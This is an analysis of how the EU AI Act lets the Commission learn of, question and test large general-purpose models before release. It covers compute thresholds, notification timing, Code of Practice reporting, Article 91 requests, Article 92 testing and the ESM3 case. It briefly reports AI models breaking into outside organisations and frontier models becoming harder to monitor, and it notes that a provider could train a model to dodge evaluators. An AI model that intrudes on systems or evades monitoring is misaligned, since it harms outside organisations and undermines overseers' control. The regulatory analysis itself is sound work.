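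An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and the provider must document its assumptions. The true total for a reported 8 × 10^24 could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Any model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could belong in the systemic-risk class. The margin allows for uncertainty in measurement and does not raise the threshold, so a developer with an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 still has to notify if its running count passes 10^25. But if it uses the same flawed method for the running count, it may never notice that it has passed the threshold.

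### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and works at 40 per cent of it, so the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days and finishes after about 72 days.

The date of the notice depends on when the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold. The table counts days from the start of training and assumes that the developer reserved the chips 60 days earlier.

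| When the developer knows | Notice due by | Time left before pre-training ends |
|---|---|---|
| On reserving the chips, 60 days before the start | 46 days before the start | 118 days |
| At the start of the run | Day 14 | 58 days |
| On crossing 10^25 FLOP | Day 28.5 | 44 days |

A developer that planned 5 × 10^25 from the outset cannot plausibly claim that it learned of the total only when it crossed the threshold, and the Commission's reading rules out that claim. Even the latest notification date leaves officials more than six weeks, plus whatever time the developer spends refining and testing the model.

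A larger cluster removes most of this margin because the legal limit stays at two weeks however fast the developer trains. With 100,000 of the same chips, the model passes 10^25 after 2.9 days and pre-training ends after 14.5. The notice is due half a day before pre-training ends if the two weeks run from the start, but more than two days after it ends, on day 17, if they run from the crossing.

Models that end up just over the threshold are also a problem. Suppose a developer plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but the later stages of training take more than it expected, and the total passes 10^25 on day 30. If the developer did not foresee this, its notice is due no later than day 44. It could publish the weights on day 35 and notify the Commission on day 44. The Commission could object that this was not "without delay", but anyone could already download the model by then.

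### What the notice contains and what it leaves out

Under Article 52(1), the notice must include the information necessary to show that the model meets the requirement. The European Commission takes this to mean, in particular, the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure document-submission platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In the worked example, a notice giving 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and a paragraph on chips, running time and utilisation would probably be enough.

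Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines list the planned release date, or whether the developer intends to publish the weights, among the contents of a notification. If the Commission's form asked for either, Article 52 would be a weak basis for requiring an answer, because neither fact helps to show that a model has passed a computation threshold. The omission is awkward because recital 112 gives planned open-source releases as a particular reason for early notice.

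An official who receives the notice can still ask for more information, and many providers will probably answer. The Commission encourages close informal cooperation during training and expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively. Much of what an official needs to know will therefore come after the notice, and getting it will depend on the provider's goodwill unless the Commission uses its formal powers.

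Notifying the Commission does not trigger a waiting period before release. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission to reply, so a developer that hears nothing has received neither clearance nor an objection.

### Arguing that a large model poses no systemic risk

Under Article 52(2), a provider may use its notice to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, even though it meets the condition. If the provider fails to show this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model stays in the class.

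The provider would most naturally argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the Commission considers that a model without them does not pose systemic risk. The Commission wants evidence in the form of benchmark results or forecasts of the model's capabilities based on its size and training. It also strongly advises providers to describe features such as the model's architecture, training data, expected use of tools and the length of text it can handle. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is harder the further the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one at 5 × 10^25.

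The European Commission also expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise as the field progresses. A model that would have been in this class in 2024 might therefore fall outside it in 2026, although it could help a malicious user just as much as before. This could favour open-weight developers that trail the leading closed models by a year or so. The Commission can reject a developer's argument that its model falls outside the class if it finds the evidence insufficient, and even if it accepts the argument, it can still designate the model on other criteria.

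Providers cannot avoid this classification by adding safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk, and that the safeguards count only towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk. This rule suits open-weight models because users can remove many safeguards after downloading the weights.

Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. No deadline applies, but the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has had the full systemic-risk duties since the model met the condition, and if it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. A developer therefore gains nothing by filing weak arguments just before release, if it already had those duties before release.

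An argument filed before training relies on forecasts, and the model may turn out stronger than expected. According to the European Commission, officials may consider information that arrives after the notice and attach conditions for a later reassessment. The provider must also notify again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, or if it learns that the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. But if the provider has already published the weights, a reversal restores its duties without giving it control over the copies.

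### When no notice arrives

A developer may fail to notify the Commission because it has underestimated its training computation, believes that its licence keeps it outside the EU market, or ignores the rule. Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk when it "becomes aware" of it without a notification. According to the Guidelines, the developer's duties then date back to when the model met the condition for systemic risk, and the developer can be fined.

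Officials may have difficulty learning that a model is coming. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP does not have to send it to anyone, so officials cannot check the estimates that matter most, those just under the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes reporting channels that the AI Office has set up. People who work with a model provider can report possible violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can submit complaints through a separate channel. These companies usually get a model only at release or in a preview shortly before. The whistleblower tool could reveal an unreported training run much earlier, but only if someone involved knows the rule and is willing to use the tool. Officials may also learn of large runs from the press or from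 developers' announcements of new clusters, although these rarely give a particular model's FLOP count.

Some releases may not require a notice yet, because models on the market before August 2025 have an August 2027 deadline. Later versions from the same provider count as the same model, so the European Commission accepts that this deadline may still apply to a current release, even one marketed under a new name. It adds that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the developer has not made public. Officials who read about an upcoming open-weight model may therefore be unable to tell whether its developer is late with a notice or doesn't owe one until 2027.

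### Designating models below the threshold

Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), a model that never reaches 10^25 FLOP enters the systemic-risk class only if the Commission designates it using the criteria in Annex XIII. Besides computation, these criteria include the types of input and output, such as biological sequences. The Commission considers that the level of autonomy or access to tools can be decisive for models used in AI agents. It can update the criteria by delegated act.

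Under Article 90, the 60-member scientific panel can issue "qualified alerts" that may prompt a designation. The European Commission reported in a press release of 30 July 2026 that the panel had recently held its first meeting, so alerts can hardly have played a role in the first year of the model rules.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on a designation, with or without an alert. Its only time limits on designation apply to the provider, which must wait six months after being designated before requesting a reassessment and must then give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

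The provider of a model designated in this way has the systemic-risk duties only once the Commission informs it of the decision. A provider that published the weights the day before could lawfully do so without the risk assessment that Article 55 requires. Because it did not have to notify the Commission, officials may well have learned of the model from its publication.

The Commission is more likely to designate a model in time if the developer sells access to it before publishing the weights, or if an earlier version has already shown worrying abilities. Officials or panel members could then study what is available, and the Commission could designate the model while the developer still held the only copy of the weights. They would have no such opportunity with a small model that first appears as a download.

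### The ESM3 case

The best-documented example of a potentially dangerous model below the threshold is ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and it fills in the rest. ESM3 has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. The weights of the smallest are free to download for academic research, while the larger two are available only through the company's API, which filters requests for safety.

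Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that the model could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They did no experiments, relying instead on the model's documentation and their own judgement. They concede that their seven steps simplify practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access, and they cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to raise the real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale also reported removing virus and toxin sequences from the open version's training data. The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is therefore weak, but a more capable successor would raise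 the same legal questions.

The main legal obstacle to designating ESM3 is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The low FLOP count matters less, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. ESM3 produces proteins, not the language, images or video that the Guidelines use to identify such models, and the Guidelines list models built specifically for physical systems among those that usually fall outside this category. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

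The Act leaves more room than the Guidelines to count ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 treats models as sufficiently general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (without human labels). The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind, though the entry could also refer to a language model that can read DNA. One could also argue that ESM3 performs a wide range of distinct tasks, but they are all within biology, and the Act does not specify whether a model can be general within one field.

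The paper probably overstates the computation used to train the open model. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for this model, the smallest, which is ten times the Guidelines' indicator for general-purpose models. But the Commission's formula, applied to the model's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens that the paper reports, gives about 6.5 × 10^21, roughly a fifteenth of the indicator. The higher figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the open model fails the computation test as well as the language test, and the case for treating it as general-purpose depends entirely on what it can do.

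The paper proposes that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising the Guidelines to cover models that are versatile within a specialised field. The Commission could do both without new legislation. Parliament and Council could also amend Article 51 so that a model can be designated without being general-purpose, which would be firmer but slow. The fourth proposal is to add biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. That would address transfers out of the EU, but not misuse within it.

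None of these options would affect the copies of ESM3 that people have downloaded since 2024. They could affect a later open model, but only if the Commission changed its interpretation beforehand and someone told it that the model was coming. Designating one model would not by itself require the developer to announce its next one, because Article 52 applies to each model separately.

### What is public about notifications

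The European Commission has said very little about the notices it expected by mid-August 2025. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports only that the AI Office has "received information" and held technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models. It does not give the number of notifications or name any company. In its answers to common questions, the Commission calls notification one of the straightforward duties and expects providers to send their notices "without any further delay". That may mean some were overdue, or the sentence may simply date from August 2025.

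Under Article 52(6), the Commission must ensure that an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models is published, subject to protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. No official list had been found by early October 2026. The article sets no date for the first version and does not specify whether the list should include models still in training.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the companies that received these, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary and had not taken part in the AI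 Office's informal dialogues. Most of these companies may have trained their models with far less than 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Office's informal contacts had still missed them a year after the duties began.

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased models secret, and competitors would learn a good deal from a public register of training runs. Because of this secrecy, a researcher who sees a very large open-weight model appear for download cannot check whether the AI Office knew about it.

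## Obtaining the evidence

A notice under Article 52 gives the Commission an estimate of a model's training computation and little else. An official deciding whether to oppose a release also needs to know what the model can do, how easily users could remove its safeguards, and when the developer plans to publish. Nearly all of that information comes from the developer, which runs the tests and may be reluctant to share the results before launch.

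### Tests that the provider must run

The Commission can fine a provider that neglects the evaluation and adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. But the article sets no date for the tests and specifies no result that would rule out a release.

Only the non-binding recital 114 calls for testing before release. It also suggests that independent outsiders might do some of the testing. If a provider published a model and tested it a week later, the Commission would have to argue that Article 55 implies testing in advance, because the provider cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded. No court has ruled on this argument, which is good for open weights but weaker for a model on the provider's own servers, where a late test can still lead to a correction.

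Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, which may cause more trouble. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives real help with cyberattacks, records the finding carefully and publishes the weights anyway. The developer has evaluated the model as Article 55 requires, but it's unclear whether the developer has mitigated the risk enough.

Annex XI, which is binding, at least requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep technical documentation. This documentation must describe in detail how the provider evaluated the model and what the results were, and must cover any adversarial testing and fine-tuning. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

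### What signatories of the Code send, and when

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is more specific, but it applies only to providers that sign it. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it may not go ahead until it finds the risks acceptable. This is the nearest thing in the EU rules to a condition for release, but the signatory writes and applies the criteria itself.

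Signatories must also run lighter tests during training at trigger points they choose in advance, such as reaching a certain amount of computation. Before release, they must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early but found nobody qualified.

The Code requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and requires signatories to take their release strategy into account. This is particularly difficult for open weights, because refusal training that any downloader can easily undo would be unlikely to pass. A signatory that wants to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model therefore has to show that the model is acceptable without its refusals, or find safeguards that downloaders can't easily remove.

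The AI Office receives two documents from each signatory. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes the company's general method for assessing and reducing risks. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days, so officials have the framework about a week before release at the latest. For a company's first systemic-risk model, the two-week rule works like a short waiting period that the AI Office cannot extend. A company that already has a framework can release its next model without this wait.

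The framework contains little about any particular model, but it can help officials prepare. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The company must also say whether, and by what process, outside actors, including governments, can influence its decision to proceed. An official who wants to object informally can therefore check whether the company has a procedure for considering the objection.

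The second document, the Model Report, includes the signatory's reasons for accepting the model's risks, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The signatory must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out the most it can do. The estimate with safeguards is a fair guide to what users will encounter when a model runs on a company's servers, but the fully elicited estimate is the better guide for open weights because people who download them can do their own eliciting.

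The deadlines decide how useful these documents are before a release:

| Document | The Code's deadline | Latest arrival at the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Access within five business days of confirmation | About one week before release |
| Model Report | By the time of placing on the market | Day of release |
| Model Report, with permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later | About three weeks after release |
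| Interim report, required if the signatory uses the delay | "Without delay" | No fixed day |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirming the update | Possibly after the changed version is available |

A signatory may use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the signatory's reasons for accepting the risks and any information about changes in the wider risk landscape. It need not contain the test results, model description or external evaluators' reports. An open-weight model could therefore circulate for three weeks before officials see the tests that justified publishing it. The AI Office's judgement of good faith can affect when the full report is due, but not when the model is released.

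If a signatory submits its report on time, the Code still does not require the AI Office to reply or the signatory to wait for a reply. But the signatory must create the report before release, even if it submits it later, so officials can ask for the finished document in the final days before release.

The timing is less clear when a company first sells access through an API and publishes the weights months later. The Model Report is due when the API opens, and it must describe the versions the company plans to make available, which should include any planned open version. If the company decides on publication only later, it must update the report when the model's "affordances" change materially, and letting anyone download and retrain the model seems to be such a change. The Code requires the company to finish the update before release only when a deliberate change to the model triggers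 it. A company could argue that publishing the same weights doesn't change the model, so it may finish the update within a reasonable time afterwards. The AI Office could resolve this uncertainty by publishing its interpretation.

Reports on existing models can also give notice of future ones. Each Model Report must outline how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities. For its most capable models, the signatory must generally send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, so officials may receive the least information just before a major release unless they ask for more.

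Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted reports unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. An American developer that worked with the US government to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons might therefore have to withhold the results, which could be the ones that matter most for open publication.

### Signatories and companies that stayed out

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies on the Commission's list of signatories. Of these, the French company Mistral is best known for publishing weights. Amazon, IBM and Cohere also signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules in some other way. This matters little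 to an official worried about a dangerous release, because the framework and the Model Report both belong to the chapter xAI signed.

Meta, which did more than any other American company to popularise open weights, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's initial August 2025 list of signatories included no major Chinese developer, although DeepSeek and Alibaba publish large open-weight models. The Code's reporting schedule therefore covers most of the leading closed models but leaves out several of the developers most likely to publish weights.

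A company that has not signed the Code must still do the evaluation and mitigation that Article 55 requires, but it has no fixed date for sending the results. The only reports it must send without being asked are the notification and, if something goes wrong, the serious incident report. The Guidelines advise non-signatories to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and warn that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission has to rely on its formal power to request information from these companies to get the evidence that signatories send under the Code.

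### How a formal request works

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55 and for any additional information necessary to assess the provider's compliance with the Act (European Commission, *Article 91*, current text). Additional information can include raw test results, internal risk memos or training logs. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for a wrong answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The scientific panel can also prompt a request by submitting a substantiated case.

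Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum period for replying to a request. The Commission could give a provider three days in an urgent case, although a court might find that disproportionate if the request covered thousands of documents. A short deadline would be easier to defend for a narrow question, such as whether and when the provider will publish the weights.

The Commission can send an Article 91 request only to the provider or its representative, not to the cloud company that trained the model, the outside laboratory that tested it, or the site that will host the download. According to Mondaq, it also lacks the power to interview staff or inspect premises, which it has when investigating AI systems within its exclusive competence. It therefore relies on the provider's written answers and on the penalties for false ones.

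Under Article 101 (European Commission, *Article 101*), the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of €15 million could be ruinous for a start-up, though the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Procedural Regulation (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing, so a fine would come well after any release that the request concerned. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in a passage on calculating the amount, but its list of powers contains only fines, so the Commission has no clear basis for imposing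 a daily penalty until the provider answers.

EU competition law distinguishes two kinds of request for information. A company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined for replying with false or misleading information. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer. The Omnibus introduced a similar distinction for AI systems supervised by the AI Office, but Article 91 has no such distinction for models. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any Article 91 request.

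According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), the AI Office nonetheless headed its first letters "Simple request for information". On the wording of the Act, a provider that ignored such a letter would risk a fine, but it could argue that the Commission had chosen a label with an established meaning in EU law, and that penalties need a clear legal basis. The Commission can avoid that dispute by adopting a formal decision when it needs an answer urgently. A company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but doing so does not by itself suspend the duty to answer.

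EU courts have set limits on similar requests in competition cases, and they would probably apply the same principles here. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. The Commission could therefore ask for a model's scores on a cyberattack test, but not for a statement that the company tested inadequately. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a request because its stated reasons were too vague. A letter asking a developer for everything it knows about a forthcoming model would be open to the same objection.

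### Asking about an unreleased model

Article 91 lets the Commission request information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" only if the information helps it assess compliance. Whether this covers a model still in training therefore depends partly on the dispute over when the Act begins to apply. Under Article 5(2) of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can send a request before it opens formal proceedings, so it does not have to establish a breach first, but it does need a duty against which to check the developer's conduct.

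The Commission has a strong case for requesting evidence from a developer that already has models on the EU market. It is already a provider, and under the Guidelines a later version of a marketed model is the same model, so the Act already applies to the next version. A company could try to avoid this by claiming that it had trained a wholly new model from scratch, and the Commission would then have to rely on its lifecycle reading.

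The notification duty gives the Commission narrower grounds for requesting information, which should work even against a newcomer. Because Article 52 applies before release, the Commission can ask how much computation a planned run will use and how the developer calculated the figure. Asking for the release date is also defensible, because a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative before placing its model on the market, and the Commission needs the date to check whether it has done so on time. Unless the developer has argued that its model poses no systemic risk, safety results are harder to obtain on this basis, since they do little to show whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

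Officials who send a request early also get less evidence. In the earlier example of a 72-day training run, an official who wrote on the day of the notice could get the testing plans, the company's risk criteria and perhaps the results of lighter tests. The most informative results come after the later stages of training, when the model is nearly ready for release. A request sent then leaves little time before the launch, and the provider may lawfully publish while it prepares its answer. Officials would do better to send two requests, one during training for plans and dates, and another timed for the final test results.

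A developer may truthfully reply that it has no plans to publish the weights, then change its mind a week later. Article 91 does not expressly require it to correct an answer that was accurate when given. The Commission could ask the developer to report any change of plan, but it is uncertain whether a single request can create a continuing duty, and a fine for breaching one would be open to challenge.

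Developers outside the EU may have legal reasons for refusing to provide evidence. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer in Hangzhou could reply that it needs this approval first. That would not excuse it under the AI Act, but the delay could last until the release.

### The first requests and their follow-up

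The AI Office sent its first information requests about three weeks after it gained the power to do so, probably on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it is well placed to know when the letters arrived. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them.

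Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first, on safety and security, covered protecting models against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The second, on transparency and copyright, went to the more than 30 companies that had stayed out of the AI Office's informal dialogues. Borak gives the figure of more than 30 for the requests as a whole, so it is unclear how many companies received safety questions. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that some companies had to answer on both subjects.

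None of the reported questions concerned a particular forthcoming release. But the safety requests covered matters relevant to such releases, especially external evaluation, and the answers should show the AI Office which developers have outsiders test their models before publishing them.

By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48. Three days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (cited in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside organisations. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin and said they covered security, external evaluation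 and the monitoring of use. These subjects closely match those of the August safety requests, so she was probably referring to the same letters. Legal experts quoted in the coverage disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, the Commission had announced no infringement finding based on any of the replies.

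The timetable gives a rough idea of the AI Office's pace. The AI Office was still reviewing replies 48 days after 24 August, and it reportedly sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic within about three months. It was using the power for the first time, and writing to dozens of companies takes longer than sending one urgent letter about one model. Even so, an exchange at this speed would have taken most or all of the 58 days that officials had after the day 14 notice in the training example.

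The letters also show how much the AI Office relies on companies' own accounts. Uuk reports on an open letter from three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Model Reports and Article 91 answers both have this weakness. An official can compare a company's answers with its earlier documents and the random samples, but a consistent but mistaken account would be hard to detect from documents alone.

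### Informal contact before and after the formal powers

The AI Office deals with developers mostly without formal requests. The European Commission describes its first tool of choice as "technical compliance dialogues", meetings at which officials and a provider go through the provider's risk assessments and practices. The Commission expected to intensify these after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the dialogues proved insufficient.

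Informal dialogue helps officials worried about an unreleased model because a company can show them early test results without anyone settling whether the Act already applies, and without conceding any legal point. But the company decides what to show. The fines in Article 101 for misleading information most naturally apply to answers to formal requests, so a company that gave officials an overly favourable picture in a meeting would probably not be fined for that alone. The companies that most need watching may also not come to the meetings, as the recipients of the transparency requests showed.

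The voluntary approach was producing uneven results in the spring of 2026. KFGO, an American broadcaster, reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, but that the Commission's talks with Anthropic were not far enough along for a spokesperson to speculate about access. The Commission could not yet compel either company to provide it.

The July incidents are the best-documented test of informal contact so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to Financial Express, which cites Reuters. An official said then that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up formally. The companies' documents were later judged insufficient, which suggests that voluntary disclosure was better at alerting officials than at answering their questions.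 The companies also expected these incidents to become public anyway, whereas a developer has less reason to volunteer doubts about a model it is about to launch.

People inside a company can report to the AI Office without the company's consent. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the whistleblower tool is open to engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a model provider. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. The general complaints tool does not help here because it excludes the duties of model providers and requires complainants to identify themselves.

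The inbox is a sensible way to learn that a company has shortened its tests or brought forward a launch, because such decisions leave traces that employees can describe and officials can then check with a narrow Article 91 request. But in a small team, the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but an engineer in California or Hangzhou could have difficulty enforcing that protection against a local employer and may have only anonymity to rely on. The Code commits only its signatories, and only to promoting a healthy risk culture. It lists not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities as one example of what indicates such a culture.

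The AI Office also needs enough staff to read all this material in time. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Financial Express, citing the Associated Press, reported 38 more staff at the end of July 2026. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted the chapter recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. Even if all 38 joined that unit, it would have about 80.

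The chairs wrote the Code on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A unit of 80 people could give each forthcoming open-weight release serious attention if it had a dozen reports to read, but with hundreds it would have to choose which ones to read before publication. It would also first have to request documents from developers that never signed the Code.

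## Testing the model before release

Written answers show the AI Office what a developer measured and how it interpreted the results. Under Article 92, the Commission can also test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the developer has not signed the Code, such a test may be officials' only source of evidence not selected by the developer.

### Grounds for a test

The Act lets the Commission test a model to judge whether its provider complies, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission may also test a model classed as having systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

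The legal ground for testing affects how soon it can start. To test for compliance, officials must first request information and find the answer inadequate. The systemic-risk ground has no such precondition, and officials can use it without an alert from the panel. The Commission nonetheless seems to prefer the slower route. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, says that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described requests for information as always being the first steps.

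The faster ground for testing does not cover a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission has designated it as posing systemic risk. Without that designation, officials could test the model only to check whether its developer had met its few duties, and testing whether the model helps with biological weapons would not show that.

On either ground, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board's opinion does not bind the Office, and the Act sets no deadline for giving it. A government whose national developer is under scrutiny can therefore give its view through the Board but cannot block the evaluation.

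### What access the Commission can demand

The Commission requests access by a formal decision, which must give its reasons and set a time limit. Article 92 itself mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation, the European Commission lists what this may include:

- access through an API, or internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights;
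- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model.

The access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use, and the list of what it covers is not exhaustive. The decision can also set minimum speeds and volumes for that access. Evaluators often run automated tests thousands of times, so a slow connection could use up most of the time they have. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

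The Commission can also order the provider to disable any logging of the testers' activity, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a provider could see which questions the testers ask and train the model to answer them more cautiously.

Neither text sets a deadline for a provider to give the Commission access to its model. Each decision sets its own, and the provider may ask for more time before it expires. The Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation, which gives it a good reason to refuse if the model is about to launch. Each decision also sets the length of the testing.

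A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that ignores a request for information, but the fine would come long after the launch. A developer willing to pay it could keep officials out until it published the weights. After publication, officials could download the model like anyone else and would need Article 92 only for what remained private, such as the source code. The power of access is therefore most useful in the weeks before release, when its legal basis is also least certain.

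### Whether the power covers unreleased models

The day after the powers took effect, the technology journalist Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". An article on the Croatian news site tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which retells a Politico report, also claimed that regulators could step in just before a company launches a more powerful model. Neither Article 92 of the AI Act nor Articles 2 to 4 of the Procedural Regulation specify at what stage the Commission may test a model.

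The argument for testing before release starts from the systemic-risk ground, which concerns risks rather than breaches. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm. Article 52 requires notification of models still in training, which would achieve little if officials had to wait for publication before examining them. The Procedural Regulation also refers to internal and employee-level access, and a company's employees normally have access to unreleased versions. Its Article 5(3), on interim measures, mentions preventing a model from being made available on the market, so the drafters evidently expected the Commission to form a view of some models before release.

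The argument against testing before release relies on the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63). If they apply to a model in development, the Commission has nothing to evaluate under Article 92. The Procedural Regulation cannot give it that power, because an implementing regulation may not add to the powers in the Act. The references to internal access don't settle the question, since they could concern the inner workings of a model already on the market.

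Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. But Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48. The official may have meant only experimental testing. EU courts protect a company's expectations only if an authority has given it precise and unconditional assurances, and an unnamed official's remark to the press would hardly qualify. A developer that refused access to an unreleased model would still quote the remark.

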